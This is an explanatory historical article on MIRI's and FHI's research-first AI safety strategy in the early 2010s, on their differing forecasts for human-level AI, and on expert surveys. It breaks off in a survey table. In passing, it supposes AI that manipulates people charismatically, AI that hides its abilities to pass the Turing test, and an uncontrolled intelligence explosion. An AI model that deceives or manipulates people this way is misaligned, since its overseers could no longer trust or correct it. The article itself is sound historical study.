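# Long AI timelines and the research-first strategy of the early 2010s

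## What was the research-first strategy, and why did it need time?

In the early 2010s, a handful of organisations and writers argued that artificial intelligence would eventually match and then surpass human abilities, and that such a machine could do irreversible harm unless its makers had first worked out how to give it safe goals. AI programs at the time did narrow tasks, such as ranking web pages, recognising speech or playing chess. The worry was about human-level AI, which could do most work, or most intellectual tasks, at least as well as a typical human. Writers of the period often used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing.

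The main organisations responded to this worry with a research-first strategy. They chose to start safety research early and mostly did not try to slow or stop AI. Whether this could work depended on how much time there was, which is why forecasts matter here.

A timeline is an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. Useful timelines give probabilities for several dates. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The forecaster's median date is 2050, the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not to have arrived, but there is still a one in ten chance, by the same forecast, that it arrives by 2030. In a survey, the median date is usually the middle one of the respondents' 50% years.

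### A very small field

The Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit, was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI. It turned to safety around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped believing that greater intelligence would bring better morals. He called the goal Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to stay beneficial even as it improves itself. Unfriendly AI would be the result of building advanced AI without first working out how to keep it beneficial.

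In 2013 the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It handed its rationality training and its conference, the Singularity Summit, to other organisations, and MIRI (2013) announced, "Now we're doing one thing: research." Its research also shifted from questions of strategy towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

The other centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll taken at FHI's conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. The two institutes worked closely. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, wrote "Why We Need Friendly AI" together, which is listed among the publications in MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014). In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said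 it would put more into technical research and leave most public outreach and strategy work to FHI, to newer groups at Cambridge and MIT, and to sympathetic individuals such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell.

This effort was tiny. In 2014, MIRI raised $1,237,557, hired two research fellows and released 14 technical papers and reports, according to its *2014 review* (2015). It found researchers mainly through workshops. MIRI's *2013 in Review* reports 227 serious applications between June and December 2013. By the time of that review, MIRI had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had attended a workshop in 2013.

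There was also little literature to build on. In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, Holden Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whether the Singularity Institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he had only limited knowledge of its output, and that by far its most important contribution was pointing out the problem in the first place. He was sympathetic to the Institute, but eleven years after its founding he could more readily credit it with raising the problem than with producing results. Outsiders had not filled the gap. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, when its staff investigated the field as a cause for philanthropy, they began by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments.

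### Safety ahead of capability

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 chapter "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is the clearest short statement of what these people wanted. It argues that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it arrives, vastly superhuman AI may well follow through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems. It also argues that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The chapter closes with recommendations for making a controlled explosion more likely.

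The central idea in those recommendations is differential intellectual progress, which means prioritising intellectual work that lowers risk over work that raises it. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* credits Muehlhauser and Salamon with the idea as a way to reduce the risks of AI. Under this approach, AI safety research should advance faster than capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, so that the first superhuman AI is safe.

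The recommendation concerns the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research, which one can in principle improve by speeding up the first or slowing down the second. Muehlhauser and Salamon did advise against accelerating general AI work. But declining to help capabilities researchers doesn't stop them, and a group with a budget of about a million dollars could hardly change the pace of a worldwide field by staying out of it. It could change the amount of safety research, because there was almost none.

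Halting AI development looked infeasible to the strategy's proponents. Companies, universities and governments all had reasons to continue, and no one had authority over them all. When Muehlhauser spoke in 2013 of convincing "the whole world to stop building AI", he was describing a hypothetical that would make slower, safer methods available, not something MIRI meant to attempt.

### The conversation of October 2013

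On 27 October 2013 five people met to argue about whether MIRI's plan made sense. They were Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser for MIRI; Karnofsky, as co-head of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic (MIRI, 2014). The 62-page record is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. MIRI edited and paraphrased it, so the wording is only close to what people said, but it gives MIRI's reasons for its plan unusually frankly.

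When Karnofsky asked what MIRI was working on and why, Yudkowsky answered that civilisation was not handling the problem of friendliness and probably would not start, "so our mission: just go do it." The strategy was to find people who could identify the theoretical problems between the present and a Friendly AI, and enough money to pay them.

Yudkowsky had little hope that researchers could take their findings to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and make its system safe. The project would have to have taken safety that seriously from the beginning. Muehlhauser offered an imperfect analogy with autopilot software, where engineers who need guarantees about a system's behaviour choose a different architecture from engineers who only want it to work. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". On this view, building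 safe AGI would require a different approach and take longer.

Yudkowsky was using thirty years as a round number, not a forecast. He used it twice more that day, when he predicted that nobody would be working on how an AI should acquire its goals and when he discussed whether some "great watershed event" might make the field take safety seriously. Such casual use is some evidence of the time horizon he had in mind, but much weaker evidence than a stated probability.

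Muehlhauser had more varied reasons for moving MIRI from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013. He thought somebody had to begin making technical progress, and no one else would. He expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to build the systems, not by anyone thinking "from a philosopher's chair". Technical problems also attracted stronger thinkers, who could then help with strategy. He was starting a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and inviting workshop participants to join. Academics responded better to technical work, and other groups had by then taken over much of the rest. None of these reasons involved a specific date for AI, and most would hold about as well if it were due in 2040 as in 2090.

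Karnofsky objected instead to the order of the work. He thought Friendly AI might be so hard that people should wait until they had better AI to help with it. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", and that pure theory in 2013 was a poor substitute. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that AI development might be faster and harder to control than anyone would like, and that by the time the tools were good there might be no time left to use them. It was also unclear whether an AI could be that helpful and still be safe.

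This exchange complicates the idea that long timelines simply favoured the plan. Yudkowsky argued for starting at once because time might run short at the end. Someone quite sure of having a century, with good tools arriving halfway through, might reasonably wait, as Karnofsky suggested. The choice depended heavily on how much time would pass between the first really useful AI and the first dangerous one, which cannot be inferred from a distant median date.

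### Research time and the deadline

Stripped down, the plan has two quantities in it. Safety research needs some number of years, and capabilities research sets the date by which it must be done. Call the starting year *S*, the years of research needed *R*, and the year human-level AI arrives *T*. The plan can work only if

*S* + *R* < *T*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the research takes thirty years and starts in 2013. It would finish in 2043, in time if human-level AI arrives in 2050 but too late if it arrives in 2030. Neither *R* nor *T* was known, so the planners could only work with a probability that the research would finish before human-level AI arrived. They could raise that probability by starting sooner or getting more done each year. They could also try to delay human-level AI, but they had mostly given up on that option.

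In one passage of the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky uses this arithmetic to set aside a possibly safe design. Amodei and Steinhardt had been pressing the case for an "oracle", a system that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. Yudkowsky said that a truly goal-free oracle could perhaps exist, but would need another 50 years of development beyond whatever Friendly AI took. This surprised Amodei, who had thought the objection was that such a system would be unsafe or incoherent. As he now understood it, the oracle was off the critical path because it was harder than something that would happen earlier. "More or less, yes," said Yudkowsky, who added that there were very few things people could not do in 200 years. Nobody in the conversation estimated how many years Friendly AI itself would need, however, so the inequality cannot be checked.

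The participants also disagreed on points that affected the deadline or the amount of work. Yudkowsky held that safety has to be built in from the start. If so, the theory must be ready when the decisive project starts designing its system, which could be years before *T*. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in a system's development they could add safety. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but far more outreach, since the builders would have to be persuaded early. Amodei doubted that components built by opaque statistical learning would necessarily make a system dangerous. If Amodei was right, much existing AI might be usable in a safe system without changes, and *R* would be smaller.

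A further difficulty is that *R* and *T* are not independent. Yudkowsky put the work of Friendly AI at about 10% getting the goals right and 90% building the rest of the AI so rigorously that those goals survived self-improvement, so most of the safety research was also research into how to build AI. Muehlhauser concluded that someone could use published Friendly AI results to build an AGI, and that somebody would. Karnofsky wanted the subject to become a large academic field like string theory, because he thought it was too hard for any small team Yudkowsky might train. Yudkowsky said this would be much more attractive if everyone could somehow know how to build a Friendly AI without anybody having known how to build an AGI five years before. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold off until all of them were ready, often with governments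 taking control. That would have meant changing *T* after all, and Yudkowsky was far less confident that politicians could be made to understand the problem.

The plan was therefore for the effort to stay small and partly private while the rest of the world built AI in the open. Muehlhauser asked how a team at a nonprofit could possibly finish first, which he called "quite a reasonable objection". Yudkowsky replied, "I don't really process things in those terms", and said that one looks at the problem and tries to pull resources towards it. A person could keep that attitude whatever their median forecast for AI's arrival, but Yudkowsky did care how much time was left. Amodei recalled hearing Yudkowsky say several times that even reforms to make science more honest might do harm by speeding up AI relative to Friendly AI, leaving less time. Yudkowsky called that a harder case to make for scientific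 debate in particular, and admitted to mixed feelings about news of academic growth in general.

The record from 2013 doesn't show whether the research-first strategy depended on long timelines or whether its supporters just happened to hold both views. If it depended on them, people who expected human-level AI within ten or fifteen years should have given up on finishing the theory and reconsidered slowing AI down. Otherwise, they would have continued the same research, with a lower chance of success, because they saw no better option.

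## When did writers on AI risk expect human-level AI?

The people behind the research-first strategy never settled on a date. In 2013, two researchers at MIRI found that their median estimates were 45 years apart. Yudkowsky was usually predicting the start of an intelligence explosion, while most of the others were predicting human-level AI.

| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Singularity Institute | 2009 | One to ten decades, probably towards the lower end | AI that improves itself into a superintelligence |
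| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist at MIT | 2009 | A few thousand years | The same |
| Carl Shulman, MIRI | 2013 | Median of 2083 | AI that can do almost anything a human can |
| Yudkowsky, MIRI | 2013 | Median of about 2035 | An intelligence explosion |
| Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI | 2013 | Nobody should be 70% sure of under 30 years, or of over 100 | The creation of "AI", loosely defined |
| Stuart Armstrong, FHI | Early 2010s | Five to eighty years | Human-level AI |
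| Nick Bostrom, FHI | 2014 | A sizeable chance by mid-century, perhaps much later | Human-level AI |

Aaronson's date is included for contrast. He was a friendly outsider with no part in the strategy, and his date shows how early the other dates looked to a well-informed computer scientist.

### One to ten decades, or a few thousand years

Yudkowsky and Aaronson recorded a video conversation in 2009, which MIRI's volunteers transcribed four years later, according to MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013). In the transcript, MIRI's *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, Yudkowsky began by saying it seems obvious that in the "not-too-distant future" people will build an AI smart enough to improve itself, and that it will keep improving until it is a superintelligence relative to us. Aaronson accepted that the laws of physics allowed this and objected only to "not-too-distant". Yudkowsky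 then gave a range of one to ten decades, "probably on the lower side of that", and Aaronson said that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him.

Aaronson's main reason was how little progress AI had made in fifty years. In the 1960s, as the story went, researchers thought computer vision would make a good summer project for an undergraduate. They had since learned that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. He didn't insist on the number, which he used to convey that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the true figure might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

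Yudkowsky replied that people had been doing science only since about Galileo's time, so Aaronson was claiming that they had four to six times as far to go as they had already come. He also argued that being unsure of the order of magnitude doesn't by itself favour thousands of years. Suppose AI research has gone on for *t* years without success, and nothing marks the present as an unusually early or late point in the whole effort. If *T* is the total time the effort will take, a standard calculation gives

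P(*T* > *x*) = *t*/*x*, for any *x* greater than *t*.

The median total is then 2*t*, so the effort has an even chance of succeeding within another *t* years. Yudkowsky counted from the Dartmouth workshop of the mid-1950s, where the field got its name, and arrived at another 50 or 60 years. He didn't adopt this as his own forecast, and he pointed out that if AI did take another 50 years, someone using the rule would still be predicting a further century two days before it arrived.

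He then suggested that Aaronson had felt that building intelligence was extremely hard and had picked a number of years that sounded equally impressive, rather than estimating how long it would take. "I think that's basically correct," Aaronson said.

They disagreed more about how AI would come. Aaronson said that if nine people in a basement could produce a superintelligence by doing some mathematics, he had no intuition that it couldn't happen within twenty years. But he thought technology rarely worked like that. He expected a global effort with plenty of warning, in which AI would pass through many stages, such as the level of an ant and then that of a frog. Yudkowsky thought AI was already past the ant and heading for the frog. When Aaronson asked how he judged such things, Yudkowsky laughed and said he didn't know.

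"One to ten decades" is a very loose forecast. It runs from 2019 to 2109, which includes both of the medians that divided MIRI four years later. But it does show that Yudkowsky thought the matter urgent when a sympathetic expert didn't. When a reader of Aaronson's blog complained that debating the singularity (the upheaval that superhuman AI would bring) was pointless, Aaronson defended Yudkowsky in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He argued that anyone who truly believed that the singularity was near, and that people could still affect how it turned out, would be sensible to be as obsessed with it as Yudkowsky was. Aaronson agreed with Yudkowsky about what was physically possible but not about when it would happen, so he could carry on with quantum computing.

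### Two colleagues, forty-five years apart

Early in 2013 a similar disagreement came up inside MIRI. It began in an online discussion of cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. One participant mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, was sceptical, and someone asked him for his own predicted date.

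Shulman put his median for "loosely human-level AI" near the end of the century. He meant the point at which it would be technically feasible to build AI that could do almost anything a human can, and he assumed that no catastrophe would stop progress first. He didn't think the estimate was very solid, and said he would change it a lot if people with strong records in technological forecasting studied the question and disagreed.

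Yudkowsky called this "enormously optimistic". If he believed it, he wrote, he would "breathe a huge sigh of relief" and spend almost all his current time and funding on launching the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over the Institute's rationality training. He would also write much more about avoiding biological catastrophes and moderating global warming. He might still work on Friendly AI, since he was better suited to it than to other things, but he would be writing mostly for his successors. But he didn't think ninety more years was a reasonable median. He thought even "uploads", computer emulations of individual human brains, ought to arrive before 2100.

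This is among the best evidence of how dates affected the strategy, because Yudkowsky said what he would do differently if he expected a later date. He would do less Friendly AI research himself and more to build a community of people who could reason well. If long timelines were what made research attractive, a later date should have led him to do more of it. He was doing the research himself, and in a hurry, because he expected human-level AI much sooner than Shulman did.

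Shulman gave several reasons for his date. People had been working on AI for sixty years or more, and computers had been getting rapidly cheaper for nearly all of that time. Everything the field had achieved therefore reflected better hardware as well as better software, and he thought hardware progress would probably slow dramatically during the century. He saw little sign that big innovations in games, speech, vision and navigation were coming much faster than before. Extending those trends suggested that AI would need decades to match people even at many tasks that seemed far easier than general intelligence. He added that expecting human-level AI before mid-century was common mainly in groups of AI researchers selected for their enthusiasm about it. He also cited an informal poll by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked researchers how far their own subfields had come.

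Even assuming that the pace could be kept up, he asked, "Are we halfway there?" His date follows fairly directly from that question. If AI had taken sixty years to get halfway and progress continued at the same rate, it would need another sixty and arrive in about 2073. On the same crude assumption, a date of 2083 means that AI was 46% of the way there in 2013. Yudkowsky's 2035 would make it 73%, and a wait of another thousand years, well short of Aaronson's figure, would make it about 6%. Nobody had a good way to measure the distance, so they were all partly guessing how hard the rest of the problem was. Yudkowsky's own argument against Aaronson, repeated for 2013, gives a median of about 2070, much closer to Shulman's date than to his own.

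Shulman also doubted that other technologies would speed things up much. Genetic engineering for intelligence might take ten or twenty years to develop and another ten to spread widely. The children would then need another twenty years to reach their most productive age, so most of the benefit would come in the last quarter of the century. Brain emulation needed very powerful hardware and much better models of the brain.

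Yudkowsky imagined learning that AI had arrived only in 2120, with no great catastrophe before then, and listed what he would have to believe. Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper computer chips, must have almost stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013. Machine learning techniques, which stock-market traders had strong reasons to improve, must have reached a plateau, stayed unpublished or never become general. Nanotechnology must have disappointed, perhaps because nobody had solved protein folding. Economic growth must have slowed, and universities must have been even more corrupt than he thought. Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher who studied brain emulation, must have been wrong about nearly every aspect of it. Yudkowsky found a few of these easy enough to believe, such as stagnation in academic AI, but all of them together were a lot to accept.

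The test was somewhat unfair to Shulman, since 2120 is well after his median, and he had answers to several of the items. Chip features were due to shrink to the size of atoms within about the period Yudkowsky mentioned, so it was quite reasonable to expect Moore's law to slow. Populations in rich countries were shrinking, which would mean fewer researchers. Sandberg's own simulation of when brain emulation would arrive gave a wide spread of dates centred around 2075.

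Yudkowsky later asked Shulman in person for an exact median, and Shulman averaged his last several predictions to get 2083. Another participant was puzzled that they hadn't sorted this out long before. Members of this community often cited the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions and know each other's estimates cannot keep disagreeing. Yudkowsky said he hadn't heard the 2083 figure until then, and that it was outside the range he had thought they all shared. Someone, apparently Shulman, replied that they had discussed similar timelines the year before.

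So MIRI chose its strategy, and reorganised around technical research at the start of 2013, although its main researchers had not agreed on when human-level AI would arrive. The date mattered to what Yudkowsky himself would do, but the organisation had no shared forecast on which to base its plan.

### "I don't know which decade"

Yudkowsky included the disagreement in his next long paper, a draft of which gave the two medians as about 2035 and about 2080. When a reader asked whether there was an explicit calculation behind 2035, Yudkowsky offered none. He suggested removing the dates and saying only that the medians were 45 years apart, because trying to time the intelligence explosion was in many ways "a huge distraction". The reader pointed out that by Yudkowsky's own account the date affected how he divided resources between CFAR and MIRI, and Yudkowsky seems to have conceded the point.

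In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that everyone at MIRI would love to know how much time was left, but that they didn't see how to get strong evidence about it. He gave the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated how much computing power would equal a human brain and predicted when supercomputers would have it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than Moravec predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. Yudkowsky argued that even if hardware mattered most, nobody knew how much of it AI would need, and "a predictable number times an unpredictable number is an unpredictable number."

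He concluded, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" He added that such ignorance still has to correspond to a probability distribution, though a broad one. Both he and Shulman had very wide ranges, but he thought the 45-year gap between their medians was too large to ignore.

Part of the gap may have arisen because they were forecasting different events. In the same paper, Yudkowsky guessed that an intelligence explosion would need much more than an improved version of existing optimisation programs, but significantly less than an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann running at high speed. An AI might therefore start improving itself while it was still worse than people at many things, and he gave charismatic manipulation as an example. His date could therefore be earlier than a date for the AI Shulman had in mind, which could do almost anything a human can.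 This probably explains no more than a few of the 45 years, though, because Yudkowsky expected AI to gain the remaining abilities quickly once the explosion began. He also treated the two medians as a real disagreement that he and Shulman were still trying to resolve.

The same date appears in Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (June 2013). He suspected that slower growth would leave more time for Friendly AI, and wrote that he would prefer worlds where "the default timelines to UFAI terminate in 2055 instead of 2035". The 2035 date could be just an illustration, but it matches the median in his draft. His wish for 42 years instead of 22 shows that he didn't feel he had plenty of time.

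### What Muehlhauser's limits allow

Muehlhauser, as MIRI's director, took a more public position in May 2013. He opened MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* with the conversation between Yudkowsky and Aaronson because their estimates had such different implications. People should work on making AI go well if it might well come within several decades, but on something else if it was surely thousands of years away. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident that AI will come within 30 years, or 70% confident that it will take more than 100.

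Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that AI arrives within *t* years of 2013. Muehlhauser's position was that a reasonable forecast must satisfy

*F*(30) < 0.7 and *F*(100) > 0.3.

A reasonable person therefore gives AI less than a 70% chance of arriving by 2043, and more than a 30% chance of arriving by 2113. These limits exclude anyone who is 80% sure that AI will arrive by 2040, or that it is thousands of years away. They allow Yudkowsky's median of 2035, as long as he puts more than 30% of the probability after 2043, and Shulman's median of 2083.

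The limits allow almost any median. A forecaster could stay within both while giving AI a 55% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 65% chance by 2043. Another could put 60% of the probability after 2113. Muehlhauser wrote that his statement constrained his distribution "quite a lot". That is true of how sure he could be, but the statement does little to show which decade is most likely. He also admitted that he hadn't explained his reasoning in detail, so the numbers 30, 100 and 70% are judgements.

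The reasons he did give were mostly about why each method of forecasting fails. Most surveys had asked unrepresentative groups, and research on expert judgement suggested that experts would forecast AI badly. Trends in computing hardware were fairly regular, but AI also needs software, and Muehlhauser knew of no comparably steady measure of software progress, except possibly in chess. Software had improved very fast in some areas and very slowly in others. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, with faster processors contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms roughly 43,000.

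Muehlhauser thought AI would probably need fundamental mathematical insights, which are particularly hard to date. In the early 1920s, David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, reportedly told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert had the order backwards. Mathematicians proved the last within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

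Muehlhauser also listed eight events that could change the pace of AI research, without knowing which would happen or in what order. Four of them would slow it down:

- Moore's law might end. Individual processors had stopped getting faster at the old rate in 2004, and programmers had to work with many processors in parallel, which is harder. The amount of computation one could buy per dollar was still rising.
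- The easy discoveries might run out, so that each new advance took more effort. He thought this was already happening in parts of AI, such as the processing of human language.
- A political, economic, technological or natural disaster might cause society to collapse.
- People might become unwilling to continue, as AI grew more powerful and they began to question whether it was wise to build machines more powerful than themselves. Muehlhauser called this "disinclination".

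The other four could speed it up:

- Neuroscientists might work out how the brain produces intelligence, and AI researchers could then copy it.
- Drugs, brain-computer interfaces or genetic selection might make scientists more capable.
- Quantum computers might help, although he expected large gains only on specific kinds of problem.
- Some event might convince governments and the public that smarter-than-human AI was inevitable and set off a race, as the launch of Sputnik had done for space travel in 1957.

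Muehlhauser noted that the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter both thought disinclination was the most likely obstacle to AI. So the idea that people might choose to slow AI down was familiar at MIRI in 2013. But Muehlhauser listed it alongside societal collapse and the end of Moore's law, as something that might change the forecast, and he didn't discuss trying to bring it about.

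The two limits are moderately encouraging for a research programme. If safety research took thirty years from 2013, anyone who accepted Muehlhauser's position would have to give it more than a 30% chance of finishing before AI arrived. They would also have to give AI more than a 30% chance of arriving within the century, which is more than enough reason to start. This argument does not require choosing between Yudkowsky's date and Shulman's.

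### The Oxford writers

Bostrom's position in *Superintelligence* (2014) was closer to Shulman's than to Yudkowsky's, though deliberately imprecise. He started from recent surveys of AI researchers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to that part of the book, gives the combined medians as 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Bostrom thought the chance of not having human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, was more than 10%, even if science continued without major disruption.

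That criticism applies more to the 90% date than to the median. Bostrom could have accepted a median of around 2040 or 2050 and still thought the researchers were too sure that AI would come this century. He thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He had been avoiding single dates for years. One list of singularity predictions gave his date as 2004, although he had spread his probability across the whole twenty-first century and well beyond it.

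He was also suspicious of the habit of predicting radical change in about twenty years, which he called a "sweet spot" for such predictions in the book. Yudkowsky's median of 2035 was 22 years away when he gave it. That doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong, but without a calculation behind the date, it's hard to rule out that the same habit influenced him.

Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, studied past predictions of AI and gave his own as a range of five to eighty years, which meant between the late 2010s and the early 2090s. The range includes both Yudkowsky's median and Shulman's, and it allows for AI arriving before a long research programme could have made much progress.

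### Were these long timelines?

These timelines were short compared with Aaronson's. Several of these people were trying to persuade others that AI might come this century at all, and critics were more likely to accuse them of expecting it too soon than too late. Shulman's median of 2083 was unusually late for the group. When Yudkowsky heard it, he told Shulman that Shulman was "the first halfway-sane person" he had ever heard put the median at 2100.

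These timelines were long for someone planning a career or founding an institute. None of these writers gave a median within the next fifteen or twenty years, and those who gave ranges allowed for many decades. That leaves time to recruit mathematicians, train them and let them work on problems with no immediate application. But "long" describes Shulman's and Bostrom's timelines much better than that of Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone else to set MIRI's research agenda. His median left 22 years to work on a problem that, by his own account, almost nobody was working on.

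Yudkowsky's reply to Shulman also suggests that the choice of research over slowing AI didn't depend on expecting AI to arrive late. He worked on Friendly AI directly because he believed AI would arrive around 2035. If he had expected it around 2083, he would have turned to training people and to other risks. He didn't propose slowing AI down in either case.

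## What did surveys of experts say, and whom did they ask?

Several people polled experts about human-level AI before the middle of 2013, and the polls taken from 2009 onwards gave median dates between 2035 and 2050. The polls were all small, and most respondents had attended a conference on advanced AI or the philosophy of AI. In FHI's conference poll of January 2011, the middle half of respondents' dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI ran from 2040 to 2080. Yudkowsky's 2035 and Shulman's 2083 fell just outside that range.

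### Two older polls

The oldest poll dates from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". Michie (1973) printed their answers only as a graph, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, reads the graph as a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

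The exact shares are uncertain. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives them as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62. They are probably numbers of people, since 62 of the 67 could easily have answered this question. If so, 25 of the 62, or 40%, chose "more than 50 years", and the median answer was 50 years, which meant 2022. As Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism*, this group doesn't seem to have been especially optimistic, despite early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

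The next poll took place in July 2006 at AI@50, a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, other prominent researchers and graduate students, and they voted with wireless handsets. One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 chose a date within fifty years, 50 chose more than fifty years, and 50 chose "never".

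Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI in 2013, had two reservations about this result. Many of the voters were students, and some might have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness, which many people doubt a machine could have. He suspected that far fewer would have said "never" if the question had been about AI replacing people in almost all jobs. Two other votes that day partly support him. Only 19 of 89 people thought we would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, and only 15 of 110 gave that answer about the brain's architecture. But even without the "never" votes, 50 of the remaining 73 people expected to wait more than fifty years, so most of this audience did not expect human-level AI by mid-century.

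AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists two more polls from these years. In 2005 William Bainbridge published forecasts from 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies such as nanotechnology and biotechnology. Few of them worked on AI, and their median estimate of when it would be possible to build a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. In 2007 Bruce Klein, an entrepreneur with ties to the Singularity Institute, collected 888 answers online, with a median between 2030 and 2050. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that AI optimists had dominated Klein's poll.

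### Two conferences and a series of emails

The first poll to ask for probabilities took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people trying to build general rather than narrow AI. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 21 people took part. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. They filled in paper forms that were not anonymous, and nobody recorded how many others had declined.

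The form asked about several milestones. The median dates for an AI that could pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be mistaken for a human, were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 50% date was 2030 for an AI that could solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, and 2045 for one that could do Nobel-quality science. The poll's 50% date for "human-level AI" therefore varies by up to fifteen years depending on the milestone used. Participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought that Nobel-level work would come before the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its mental superiority.

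The participants also considered how their estimated dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. The dates moved by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, though some of the forms said $1 billion because of a typing error. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and some thought that so much money would slow it down. If they were right, a sudden increase in investment posed little threat to plans for a long safety programme.

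Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with the Dartmouth poll, but it's hard to see how. At Dartmouth, 81% of voters chose either "never" or a date after 2056, while the median date at AGI-09 was 2040.

FHI's conference poll followed in January 2011. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 anonymous forms, from about 41% of the participants. They asked about AI that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", a demanding standard that included tasks needing scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Individual 50% dates ranged from 2030 to 3050, and the latest 90% date was the year 10,000. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the sample was self-selected and that some participants had come in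 groups whose members probably shared similar views, which would leave fewer than 35 independent opinions.

In 2011 Alexander Kruel started emailing questions to researchers and publishing their replies on LessWrong, a community blog where many people worried about AI risk. His interviewees, listed in *Interview series on risks from AI*, included the AI researchers Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Kruel asked about AI that could at least roughly match people in science, mathematics, engineering and programming, even if it was much stronger in some of these than in others. By May 2013, MIRI counted 33 experts among his interviewees, 19 of whom had given all three dates. Their medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and 20 full answers but gives the same medians.

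These dates are probably early partly because of Kruel's definition. An AI could meet it without common sense or social skills, both of which Sandberg and Bostrom required. Kruel's emails also had "possible risks from artificial intelligence" in the subject line, so people who found the topic silly could easily ignore them, though some replied. When Kruel asked Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, for the probability that badly made AI would cause human extinction, Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."

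### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher also at FHI, ran the largest of the polls taken from 2009 onwards. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 answers. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their definition.

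| Poll | When | Answers and response rate | What the AI can do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67, rate unknown | Show adult human intelligence | – | About 2022 | – |
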